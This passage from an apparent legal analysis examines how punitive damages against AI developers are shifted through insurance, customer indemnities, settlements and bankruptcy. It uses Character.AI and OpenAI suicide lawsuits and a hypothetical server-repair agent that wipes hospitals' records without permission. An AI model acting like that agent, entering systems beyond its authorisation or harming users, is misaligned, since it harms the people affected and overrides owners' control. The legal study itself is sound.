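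This theory fits a $200 million punitive award poorly, because the award is too small to be a catastrophe for Anthropic or OpenAI, and such awards are too rare for an insurer to learn much from past claims. One tool Trout lists is refusing to pay when a customer has been grossly negligent. An insurer that did this would reject most claims for punitive damages, which usually require conduct at least that bad. The insurer would then preserve deterrence by leaving the developer to pay the penalty itself.

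Anat Lior's *Insuring AI* (2021) is more optimistic about insurers, and argues that they can help prevent harm from AI as well as compensate for it. Lior also thinks that insurance can encourage competition, because small companies find it harder than large ones to spread their risks. The point about competition is convincing, and is a good reason not to ban AI insurance merely because it creates some moral hazard. The claim about prevention was largely a prediction, since there was little AI insurance to study in 2021.

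Several start-ups are now trying to make it come true, including AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, according to LawAI. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC raised $15 million in 2025 to insure AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and that its investors include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Businesses run these agents many times a day, so insurers may soon have enough small failures to learn which precautions work. They could then give a shop a sensible discount for a safer customer service agent. But to price the chance that a jury will find a developer's executives reckless, insurers would still need to know what those executives had read before the release.

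## AI contracts: can a customer or supplier be made to pay the developer's penalty?

A developer that can't get an insurer to pay a punitive award may try to recover the money from a customer. Businesses that build products on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft promise in their contracts to cover some lawsuits against the model's provider. Read literally, a few of these promises would cover punitive damages for the provider's own recklessness. A California court probably wouldn't enforce them that far, and most customers couldn't pay such an award.

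### What the contracts cover

An AI company that promises to "indemnify" its customers usually means that it will cover copyright claims. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* commit the company to defend business customers sued for infringing intellectual property by using Claude, and to pay any resulting judgment. The promise does not apply if the customer should have known it was infringing somebody's rights, or if the claim arises because the customer altered the output or combined it with other companies' technology. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a similar promise about its models' output, but not for businesses that ignored or switched off its safety features. Google Cloud covers claims over both its training data and its models' output, although wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* limits the output promise to services the customer pays for.

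These promises move costs from the customer to the developer, and they don't apply when an AI product injures somebody.

Customers also agree to cover some claims against the developer. Anthropic's customers must defend it, and pay any judgment against it, when an outsider's claim relates to the customer's data or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy or certain other restrictions. OpenAI's customers take on more under the May 2025 version of its services agreement. They must cover claims related to any application they build on its models and to "Customer Content", which includes the model's output as well as the customer's input. A customer that follows every rule could therefore owe OpenAI money because of the model's output. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* covered only the input.

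Google's cloud customers agree to cover claims over their data, applications and projects, and over breaches of its acceptable use policy, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and summarises them with AI. In October 2026 Google extended the customers' promise to breaches involving AI agents. An agreement quoted in Law Insider's *Microsoft’s Indemnification Clause in Online Subscription Agreement* requires customers to defend Microsoft if their data or software infringes someone else's intellectual property. Microsoft's general customer agreement has also required customers to defend the company against claims that their use of a product broke the law or harmed someone.

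The contracts also limit what the two businesses can claim from each other. Anthropic's contract generally caps what either side owes the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and excludes "exemplary" damages. OpenAI's and Google's contracts have similar limits. OpenAI's January 1, 2026 agreement still excluded punitive damages between the parties, according to ConductAtlas.

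These limits do not bind outsiders, so they would not reduce punitive damages that a hospital won from Anthropic if it had never signed Anthropic's terms. They matter more when the hospital sues the customer instead. If a faulty model forces a customer to pay the hospital $25 million, and the customer has paid the developer $2 million in fees over the past year, it may be able to recover only $2 million from the developer.

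| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the customer covers | Its data, and use that breaks the rules | Its applications, inputs and outputs, and use that breaks the rules |
| Exception for the developer's own misconduct | Fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law and breach of contract | None |
| Does the twelve-month fee cap limit the customer's promise? | No | No |
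| Does the exclusion of punitive damages limit it? | No | Arguably, unless the customer broke the rules on use |

### Following a $100 million award

Suppose a small software company uses a developer's model to build an agent that repairs servers. The company breaks the developer's usage policy by letting the agent into systems without their owners' permission, and the agent wipes the records of several hospitals. The hospitals sue the developer, and a jury awards them $25 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages, because the developer's executives had seen the model destroy data in tests and released it without a warning. The developer then asks the software company to pay.

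If the developer is Anthropic, the customer has promised to pay "any judgment" a court grants on a claim relating to use that broke the policy. This claim does, and "any judgment" would ordinarily include punitive damages. But the customer owes nothing to the extent that the hospitals' allegations arise from Anthropic's own wilful misconduct or violations of law. In California, wilful misconduct includes acting with complete disregard for the consequences, so the exception probably covers nearly everything that would justify punitive damages there. The software company might still owe some of the $25 million.

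OpenAI's agreement has no such exception. The customer covers "any liabilities, damages, and costs" payable to an outsider, and the $100 million is a liability. The customer could point to a separate clause under which neither party is liable for punitive damages. The older Business Terms exempted indemnities from that clause. The later agreement drops that exemption but keeps the one in the clause that caps liability at a year's fees, so the omission looks deliberate. OpenAI could reply that the clause only stops the two companies from seeking punitive damages from each other, and that a bill from the hospitals is an ordinary loss.

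The software company may not be able to use this defence, because the exclusion of punitive damages does not apply to a customer that breaks OpenAI's restrictions on use. If the company broke those restrictions by entering the hospitals' systems, it owes the full $100 million on the wording alone. A customer that followed them has a much better argument against paying.

Google Cloud defines the liabilities covered by its indemnities to include damages "finally awarded against the indemnified party" by a court, and the definition makes no exception for punitive damages.

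A developer's own suppliers are less likely to pay the penalty. Under standard terms like Google's, a cloud company covers a developer that rents computing power against intellectual property claims over the cloud company's own services, but not against claims that the developer's model hurt somebody. The largest developers negotiate their own contracts, but a cloud company would have little reason to accept liability for what a developer's executives knew.

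### Would a court enforce the promise?

California law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with most American customers, and California courts narrowly interpret promises to cover someone else's wrongdoing. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), a dispute between a home builder and a window maker, the state's supreme court explained that a business must use particularly clear language if it wants a contract to protect it from its own active negligence. OpenAI's clause doesn't mention OpenAI's negligence, let alone its recklessness. A judge could hold on that basis alone that the customer promised to pay only for its own mistakes.

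In *Crawford*, the window maker had to help pay for the builder's legal defence, even though the jury found that the window maker was not negligent, because it had promised to defend claims about its work. A customer could similarly owe a developer's legal fees in a case that turns out to be entirely the developer's fault, unless the contract provides otherwise.

Section 2773 of the Civil Code voids even a clearly worded agreement to indemnify someone for a future act if that person knows, when acting, that the act is unlawful. This would cover a developer that knowingly broke a safety statute, but it applies less clearly to recklessness. The executives in the hospital case, for example, knew that their model was dangerous but may have believed that releasing it was legal.

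California's section 1668 bars contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), a case about a barbecue sauce, the California Supreme Court held that the section also prevents a company from limiting the damages it owes for wilful injury. The same court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that a release signed by the mother of a disabled girl, who drowned at a city summer camp, could not protect the city from a claim of gross negligence.

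Both cases involved people who had signed away their rights. But in the hospital case the victims keep their full claim against the developer, and the contract only determines who bears the cost afterwards. The developer could therefore argue that an indemnity does not exempt it from any liability. That argument is reasonable for compensation but much weaker for punitive damages, because the California Supreme Court refused in *PPG* to let a wrongdoer pass on its punishment even to an insurer whose mistake had helped bring about that punishment. A customer that had no part in the executives' decision is less suitable to punish than that insurer.

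New York is more permissive about indemnities between businesses. Its highest court held in *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk* (1985) that public policy forbids them only for injuries that the protected party caused intentionally. A developer there might recover the compensation it paid for harm caused by its own gross negligence. But the same court later refused to let insurers cover punitive damages, and it would probably also refuse to enforce a customer's promise to pay them.

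The timing of the promise also matters in California. Under section 2774, an agreement to indemnify somebody for an act already done is valid even if that person knew the act was wrong, unless it was a felony. Suppose that, after the verdict, a wealthy investor promises to pay the $100 million. The distinction makes sense for deterrence, because a promise nobody expected can't have encouraged the executives to release the model. But if developers come to expect such rescues, the promise has the same effect as one made in advance. The promise defeats retribution whether or not anyone expected it. It seems unsettled whether section 2774 would prevail over the policy in *PPG*.

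A judge may never see the dispute, because both Anthropic and OpenAI require private arbitration with their customers. California courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision over a mistake of law, although they make narrow exceptions for public policy. An arbitrator who enforced the contract as written could therefore order a payment that a court would have refused.

### Could the customer pay?

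If the software company has only $20 million, the developer can recover at most that amount and must pay the other $80 million itself. The hospitals don't have to wait while the two companies argue, because the developer owes them the whole judgment.

Partial recovery can still weaken deterrence. Suppose, as in the insurance example, that better tests would cut the yearly chance of a punitive award from 10% to 5%. With a $100 million award, the tests would save the developer an expected $5 million a year. If the developer were sure that courts would enforce a customer's promise to reimburse $20 million, the tests would save it only $4 million, so it would skip them if they cost $4.5 million. If it thought there was only a one-in-four chance of enforcement, it would expect to recover $5 million of any award. The tests would then save it $4.75 million, so it would run them.

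Individual users are even less able to pay. They too agree to cover Anthropic's losses from their breaches of its terms, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, which has found similar clauses on 233 platforms. But if a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm, the developer may have a valid claim against the criminal that isn't worth the cost of a lawsuit.

Customers with enough money to pay a developer's penalty are usually better able to refuse to indemnify the developer. The agreement OpenAI offers the US government has no customer indemnity. Other buyers might not get the same terms, because federal agencies generally can't make open-ended promises to spend money that Congress has not approved. But a large bank's lawyers would notice a promise to pay for OpenAI's mistakes and could ask OpenAI to remove it.

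A developer might also hesitate to use the promise, because the party that pays usually controls the defence, including the choice of lawyers. OpenAI could take part at its own expense, and the customer would need OpenAI's consent to any settlement that left OpenAI liable, impaired its rights or required an admission. Anthropic can reject only settlements that require it to admit wrongdoing or liability, or to take on continuing duties. Few developers facing a $100 million verdict and questions about their executives would want a small software company to run the case. Suing a customer to enforce the promise would also alarm other customers.

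### Raising prices

A developer can try to recover an award by raising its prices, and it doesn't need anyone's consent to do so. Anthropic can raise its published prices on 30 days' notice, and OpenAI can on 14 days' notice. But a past award doesn't make a price increase more profitable, so a developer that could gain from one could have raised its prices before the award.

Suppose a developer spends $10 a month to serve each subscriber, and that at a monthly price of *P* dollars it has 60 − *P* million subscribers. Its monthly profit, in millions of dollars, is

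(*P* − 10)(60 − *P*) − *F*,

where *F* is any fixed sum it owes, such as a punitive award it has already lost. Profit is highest at $35 a month, whatever *F* is. At that price, 25 million people subscribe. The developer could try to recover a $100 million award by adding $4 to each subscriber's bill for a month, but four million of them would leave and its profit would fall by $16 million.

Expected future punitive awards raise the developer's most profitable price if they grow with each additional subscriber. If each subscriber adds $4 a month in expected punitive damages, the monthly cost of serving one rises to $14, and the most profitable price rises to $37.

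| Situation | Cost per subscriber | Price | Subscribers | Monthly profit before any past award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expected penalty | $10 | $35 | 25 million | $625 million |
| Price raised to recover a past $100 million award | $10 | $39 | 21 million | $609 million |
| Expected penalty of $4 per subscriber | $14 | $37 | 23 million | $529 million |
| Tests cost $1 and halve the expected penalty | $13 | $36.50 | 23.5 million | $552 million |

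Subscribers pay half of the expected penalty in this example, but the developer is still $96 million a month worse off than it would be without liability, so it still has a reason to be careful. If it can halve the penalty with tests that cost $1 per subscriber, its profit rises by about $23 million, so it runs the tests.

In a very competitive market, prices might rise by the full $4 if every developer faced the same expected penalty. But a developer that ran the tests could charge $1 less than its rivals and take their customers. Unlike most costs, punitive damages are also something a careful company should hardly ever owe. If only one developer is reckless, it can pass on very little, because its rivals have no reason to raise their prices and its customers can switch to them. Anthropic's business customers, for instance, can cancel at any time.

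The example leaves out some complications. After an award, a company may decide that future awards are more likely than it thought and raise its prices. A developer that has kept prices low to attract customers may also have room to charge more. And some risks do not grow with the number of subscribers. If a single decision to release a model creates nearly all the danger, the expected penalty is a fixed cost, which affects whether the developer releases the model but not what it charges.

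### Why let businesses choose who pays?

Businesses have good reasons to divide these risks by contract. The software company in the hospital case decided what its agent could access, and the developer may have had no way to monitor it. A customer that has to pay for harm caused by breaking the rules has a reason to follow them. A business that takes on more risk can also demand a lower price. Judges usually respect such bargains because the companies know their own operations better than a court does.

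This reasoning can hold even when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a customer agrees to pay for all the harm a model causes others, and expects this to cost $10 million a year, or $5 million if the developer runs extra tests. The customer will pay up to $5 million more for the tested model. If the tests cost $3 million, the developer will run them, just as it would if it had to pay for the harm itself.

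The bargain fails if the customer can't tell whether the developer ran the tests. The customer will then offer the same price either way, the developer will save $3 million by skipping the tests, and more outsiders, who had no say in the contract, will get hurt. A customer with little money may also agree too readily to cover a huge loss it could never pay.

Customers are in a particularly bad position to judge the risk of punitive damages, which depends largely on what a developer's executives knew and chose to ignore. An insurer can ask to see test results before it sets a premium, but a small business clicking "I agree" will not see them. There is a decent case for letting developers recover compensatory damages from customers whose misuse caused the harm, but almost none for letting them recover punitive damages. Anthropic's terms already come fairly close to this division.

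### Laws against shifting liability

California's SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, would have voided contract terms, such as customer indemnities, that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to somebody else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act, another safety bill for the largest models, had very similar wording.

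That wording would not affect ordinary insurance, because an insurer doesn't take on liability in exchange for access to a model. It would protect a customer only when the developer was liable for violating the bill itself. If the hospitals sued under ordinary tort law, the developer could still try to use the indemnity.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, covers ordinary injuries more fully. It would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings and other defects. Section 201 would make a term in a contract between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if it "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability" for such harm.

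Section 201 clearly could void a clause that limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, if a court found the limit unreasonable. It much less clearly voids a customer's indemnity, which only decides who bears the cost afterwards and does not limit what the developer owes the hospitals. The drafters addressed indemnities in section 302, so they could have done so in section 201 too. The bill's sponsors describe section 201 in nearly the same words as its text, without mentioning customers' indemnities, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

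This gap could undo another part of the bill. Under Section 302, a court must dismiss a deployer from a lawsuit at the deployer's request if the developer is before the court and can pay, and the deployer did not substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. Suppose the software company had followed every rule and the court dismissed it. Under an agreement like OpenAI's, the developer could still make the company pay, because the hospitals' claim was related to the company's application. A judge might read "unreasonably limits liability" broadly to prevent this, but it would be safer for Congress to add the word "shifts".

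Section 201 may also help customers by keeping disputes over indemnities out of arbitration. Its language about forums and procedures seems meant to invalidate arbitration clauses. If it does, these disputes could go before judges who can apply the rule against passing on punitive damages. A developer would argue that the section covers only claims about the original harm, not a later dispute over who pays.

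Section 301 doesn't list punitive damages as a remedy. It allows "damages, restitution, or other compensation on behalf of individuals", which sounds like money to make up for a loss. It also lets the US attorney general seek civil penalties but sets no amount or maximum, so a developer couldn't estimate them from the bill. Victims could probably still seek punitive damages under state law, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states keep stronger protections.

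Section 302(d) gives deployers a right to indemnity from the developer, including their legal fees, when a court has held them liable in the developer's place because the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction, or otherwise beyond reach. The right could be valuable against a foreign developer that has money and a home court willing to enforce it. If the developer is insolvent, the deployer has to pay the victims and then seek repayment alongside the developer's other creditors.

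## Character.AI: punitive claims against a company that settles and goes bankrupt

A developer that can't pass a punitive award on to an insurer or a customer may still avoid paying one by settling before a jury decides or by running out of money. Character.AI settled the best-known claims against it in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy nine months later. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, former Google engineers, founded the company in 2021. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and many of its users were children.

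### The Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court on October 22, 2024, according to Law360's case record for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Fortune (2026) reports that her suit and later ones included claims of negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. Garcia also asked for punitive damages, alleging that the defendants knew the app was dangerous for children and offered it to them anyway.

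Garcia benefited from suing in federal court. In Florida's state courts, a plaintiff must show a judge some evidence of gross negligence or intent before adding a punitive claim, and Jeremy Banner's estate failed at that step in its case against Tesla. Federal courts do not apply this rule, so Garcia could ask for punitive damages in her first complaint, before she had seen any of the companies' documents.

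In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, though not about the ideas its characters expressed, and said she was not prepared to treat the model's output as speech at that early stage. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Humanoid Liability, a website about AI lawsuits, overstates the ruling by describing it as establishing that chatbots are products and not protected speech.

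Google said it had no part in designing or running the app. But Garcia alleged that the founders had left Google because it had refused, partly over safety, to release their earlier chatbot. Google later supplied Character.AI with computing power. In August 2024 it rehired both men and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and buy out its investors. Conway held that Google might be liable for supplying a component of the product and for knowingly helping Character.AI to distribute it.

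Having Google as a defendant made Garcia much more likely to collect compensation, but it helped her punitive claim less. A jury sets punitive damages separately for each defendant, based on that defendant's conduct. If the jurors had ordered Character.AI to pay $100 million in punitive damages and found Google merely careless, Google would not have owed any of that money.

More families sued. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025* lists new cases in Colorado and New York and an earlier one by two Texas families. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports that one of these complaints accused the app's creators of marketing it to children and then walking away "a billion dollars richer".

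In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that they also agreed to settle the Colorado, New York and Texas suits. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the court filings. Garcia's trial had been due to start in November 2026.

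### What a settlement does to punishment

Punitive damages depend on whether senior people knew about the danger and ignored it, and a settlement leaves that question without an official answer. This matters to other victims and to the public. A defendant that loses on a point at trial sometimes can't contest it against the next plaintiff, but after a settlement the next plaintiff has to prove everything from the start.

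Punitive damages can still affect the size of a settlement. Suppose a family has a 40% chance of winning $10 million in compensation and a 10% chance of winning another $50 million in punitive damages. Its claim is worth $9 million on average, including $5 million for the possible punitive damages. A developer that settles for $9 million therefore pays for that risk. But the parties will probably label the whole payment as compensation, which an insurer may cover even in California.

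Insurers may have paid part of Character.AI's settlements in the teenagers' cases. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the advertising news site PPC Land, quotes a bankruptcy filing that lists "reimbursements for certain legal settlements" from insurers among the company's receipts. The passage does not identify the settlements or say how much the insurers paid. If the teenagers' cases were among them, insurers covered part of a cost that the threat of punitive damages had increased.

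Keeping the settlement amount secret weakens deterrence of other companies. A developer deciding how carefully to test a companion chatbot for children can't find out whether Garcia received $1 million or $100 million. Insurers that contributed to the settlement may know the amount and could use it when setting other developers' premiums.

The lawsuits seem to have influenced Character.AI. In November 2025, before it settled, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. The punitive claims weren't the only pressure on the company. In September, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information about its child safety measures, and a Senate subcommittee had heard from bereaved parents. Still, the threat of punitive damages can lead a company to change its product even if no court ever awards them.

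In hindsight, the families seem to have been wise to settle. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, which automatically paused most lawsuits against it. If Garcia had refused to settle, the pause would have stopped her case against the company within weeks of the trial.

### A bankruptcy with $59 million in the bank

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which under American law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

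Character.AI's operational problems were probably larger than its legal ones, and it would have been in trouble even if nobody had sued it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures from the chief executive's declaration, first reported by 404 Media. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

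Legal liability made a rescue harder. In a declaration described in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026), a banker said that an earlier bank had approached about 28 parties and received one proposal, which came to nothing. The usual feedback was that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". This is a form of deterrence, because owners get less when they sell a company that has harmed people. But it came too late to recover the money Google had paid out in 2024.

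Bankruptcy law sometimes lets creditors recover payments like those in Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI, if the company was insolvent and got too little in return. The federal rule covers only the two years before a bankruptcy filing, and Character.AI filed about ten weeks too late for it to reach the deal. State laws generally reach back four years. Nobody has shown that the deal was improper, and Character.AI may well have been solvent at the time.

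The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not explain how the court will treat the injury suits. The company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors includes Kentucky and Pennsylvania, which have both sued it. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the two founders as defendants, which could matter more now that the company has little money. The bankruptcy pause on lawsuits does not normally protect founders or co-defendants, and since *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) a bankruptcy plan can't release them from victims' claims without the victims' consent. A family that has not settled can therefore still seek punitive damages from Google, if it can prove that Google's conduct was bad enough to justify them.

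It is unclear whether Google and Character.AI had promised to cover each other's liability. A promise by Google would be valuable to Character.AI's creditors, but one by Character.AI would be worth much less to Google, because a bankruptcy court disallows a co-defendant's claim for reimbursement while the amount still depends on future events. If Google had already paid, it could claim the money alongside other creditors.

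### Last in line

Punitive damages rank very low when a company is liquidated. Under section 726(a) of the Bankruptcy Code, the trustee first pays priority claims, such as the costs of the case and some wages and taxes. Ordinary unsecured creditors come next, including injured people owed compensation, followed by most creditors who filed late. Paragraph (4) puts fines, penalties and punitive damages after all of them, except to the extent that they compensate the claimant for an actual financial loss. Only interest and the company's owners rank lower. A plaintiff can't get ahead of other creditors by obtaining a lien on the company's property, because the trustee can cancel a lien that secures a punitive claim.

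Suppose a bankrupt developer has $32 million left after the costs of the case. It owes one family $20 million in compensation and other victims and suppliers $30 million, for a total of $50 million in ordinary claims. A jury has also awarded the family $100 million in punitive damages.

| | Amount owed | Paid if punitive damages rank last | Paid if they rank equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family's compensation | $20 million | $12.8 million | $4.3 million |
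| The family's punitive damages | $100 million | $0 | $21.3 million |
| Other victims and suppliers | $30 million | $19.2 million | $6.4 million |
| The developer's owners | | $0 | $0 |

When punitive damages rank last, every ordinary creditor gets 64 cents on the dollar and the punitive award gets nothing. If punitive damages rank equally with other claims, every creditor gets about 21 cents on the dollar. The family's total doubles to $25.6 million, and the extra $12.8 million comes entirely from the other victims and suppliers. The owners lose everything in both cases, so equal ranking would punish the other creditors instead of them.

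The award costs the owners money only if some is left after the ordinary creditors are paid. If the developer had $120 million, it would pay the $50 million of ordinary claims in full, and the other $70 million would go to the family instead of the owners. More generally, with assets of *A* million dollars and no interest to pay, the punitive claim receives *A* − 50 million dollars, up to its full $100 million, and nothing if *A* is below 50. This ranking serves retribution about as well as a ranking rule can, because all the money paid on the punitive claim would otherwise go to the owners.

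Punitive damages do little to deter a company that is poor. The owners of a developer with $32 million already expect to lose all of it if they cause $50 million of harm, so a further $100 million in punitive damages changes nothing for them. Ranking punitive claims equally with other creditors' claims might help indirectly, because lenders who feared having to share the assets would charge reckless developers more interest, much as an insurer with risk-rated premiums would. But injured children would also have to share, and they can't adjust their terms in advance, while lenders can protect themselves by taking security. Start-ups like Character.AI also raise much of their money by selling shares, so they may have few lenders.

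Section 726 applies directly only to liquidations. In *United States v. Reorganized CF&I Fabricators* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a judge in a Chapter 11 case can't demote a claim simply because it is a penalty. The low ranking still affects Chapter 11 cases indirectly, because any creditor who votes against a reorganisation plan must receive at least as much as it would in a liquidation. In the example, a supplier who would get 64 cents in a liquidation could block a plan that offered it 21.

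Courts have gone further in cases with thousands of victims. In the reorganisations of Johns-Manville, which made asbestos products, and A.H. Robins, which sold the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, they ruled out punitive damages to leave more money for compensation. But Robins's shareholders still received stock worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the company that bought it. If there is enough money to pay the owners, the argument that punitive damages would only hurt other victims is much weaker.

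Character.AI could be closer to that situation than its bankruptcy suggests. It had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed. Disney had prepaid $7.5 million of the $20 million it offered for a licence and some other assets, and still owed $12.5 million. The winning bid for the app includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). These sums total $96.6 million. The company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so it might have about $75 million left at the end of December, before lawyers' fees.

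If Character.AI's debts are close to $50 million, its ordinary creditors could be paid in full, with some money left for penalties. If the pending claims are much larger, the states will collect nothing on their civil penalties, which rank with punitive damages, below ordinary creditors' claims.

### Selling the product without the penalty

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer will get the brand, the app and the AI models. Harrison Dupré (2026) identifies its backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The judge still has to approve the sale at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

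Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a court transfer a company's assets to a buyer without most of the claims attached to them. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI told creditors that it wanted to sell "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". People who were harmed can still claim a share of the sale price from the old company, but they can't pursue their claims against the app's new owner.

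Smirks and Pangs signed a contract in November, when its offer was only $10 million. The contract required an order finding that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" from before the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Suppose a jury awarded punitive damages next year because Character.AI had knowingly endangered a child in 2025. If the final order has the same term, the app could keep operating under the same name, with the same models, and the award would fall on a company that no longer runs it.

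There is a good case for allowing this. The 28 parties approached before the bankruptcy made no usable offer, while the auction drew two buyers who paid more than $52 million between them. Competition explains some of the difference, but few people would pay much for an app that came with an unknown number of punitive claims. Creditors, including victims, share the higher price. The buyer also did nothing wrong. Neither did PPG, but it had bought the wrongdoer's stock and not just its assets.

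A company that buys a bankrupt business can take on liability for compensation without taking on liability for punitive damages, as happened with General Motors. In 2009 a new company bought GM's business and agreed to cover injuries from later accidents in cars that the old company had built. Drivers then sued over faulty ignition switches that the old company had known about. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the new company had not agreed to pay punitive damages for the old company's conduct. The same court had held in 2016 that some owners could sue the new company despite the sale order, because the old company had never told them about the defect or given them proper notice of the sale.

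That exception could matter for a chatbot, because a parent who doesn't yet know what it said to their child can hardly file a claim before the deadline. The Polinsky and Shavell formula multiplies damages to account for such victims, since they are the least likely to sue.

After a sale, the new owner is still liable for its own conduct, and governments can influence that conduct. The attorneys general of 42 states moved to block the sale over children's privacy, and Character.AI now says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to Smirks and Pangs. In its suit over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a doctor, Pennsylvania seeks an order to stop the conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). States can generally pursue such orders during a bankruptcy, although they can't collect money outside it.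 When a company is about to close, a condition on its sale may protect more children than a penalty that is paid only after other claims.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces similar allegations and has far more money. Adam Raine's parents asked for punitive damages in their suit against it. They did so on behalf of his estate, because California does not allow punitive damages for a family's own loss in a wrongful death case. Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

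No punitive verdict against OpenAI over a user's death appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

If a court awards punitive damages against OpenAI, the ranking of claims will hardly matter. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round in 2025, and a $100 million award would be 0.25% of that. The company and its owners would bear the whole penalty unless it had offshore insurance, and no other victim would get less because of it. OpenAI might not notice one such loss, though it would surely notice dozens.

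In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about suicide, which moved the case from recklessness towards intentional misconduct. A defendant can lose its insurance cover over such an allegation, as Meta did, but the Raines can take that risk because OpenAI is wealthy enough to pay them without insurance.

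## The Australian building union case: penalties that must be paid personally

Executives who release a dangerous model usually pay no part of a penalty against their company. If a court penalises them as well, the company can often reimburse them. Australian judges can prevent reimbursement for some civil penalties. In *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v Construction, Forestry, Mining and Energy Union* (2018), the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, held that a judge may order a union official to pay a penalty himself and refuse any reimbursement from his union.

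### The blockade

In May 2013 Joseph Myles was a vice president in the construction division of the CFMEU, the building union. He wanted the union to have a delegate at a railway site in Melbourne. The contractors had refused because the site already had a delegate from another union, which was party to the workers' agreement. At noon on May 16, during a concrete pour, Myles and about 20 others parked nine cars across the only vehicle entrance. He told a manager that they had lost their keys and were waiting for roadside assistance. They stayed for two and a half hours, while the concrete in four waiting trucks spoiled. The contractors later had to demolish the part of the wall they had already poured. Myles asked, "Do you want a war or a delegate?" when he came back the next day.

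Myles and the union admitted three violations of the Fair Work Act, which forbids this kind of coercion. The maximum penalty per violation was A$10,200 for Myles and A$51,000 for the union. Justice Mortimer of the Federal Court ordered Myles to pay A$18,000 and the union A$60,000.

The union could easily afford both penalties. Its branch for Victoria and Tasmania had net assets of almost $59 million. The union had violated industrial laws 106 times between 1999 and 2015. The judge found that Myles and the union had expected union funds to cover any penalties. She wrote that if the union paid Myles's penalty, the deterrent effect on him would be "diminished almost to the point of disappearance", so she ordered the union not to indemnify him.

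### An order against the official, not the union

An appeal bench of the Federal Court set that order aside. James Allsop, the court's chief justice, thought that if a judge could stop a union from giving Myles money, a judge could also stop a bank from lending him money or his family from helping him.

All five High Court judges agreed that Mortimer had no power to make the order. Section 545 of the Act allows "any order the court considers appropriate", but the judges read this as covering only orders that prevent, remedy or compensate for a violation. Section 546 allows a court to order a person to pay a penalty, but it authorises orders only against that person. It therefore did not authorise an order against the union over Myles's penalty, even though the union was also a wrongdoer.

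Four of the five judges held that a court could instead order Myles not to seek or accept the union's money. No section of the Act mentions such an order, but the majority reasoned that a power to impose a penalty includes whatever is reasonably required to make the penalty effective. The penalty was meant to deter, which depended on Myles feeling its "sting or burden". The union's lawyers had conceded that a judge could set terms for payment, although the Act doesn't mention that either. The majority saw no reason why a court that could lighten the burden in this way could not also ensure that Myles bore it.

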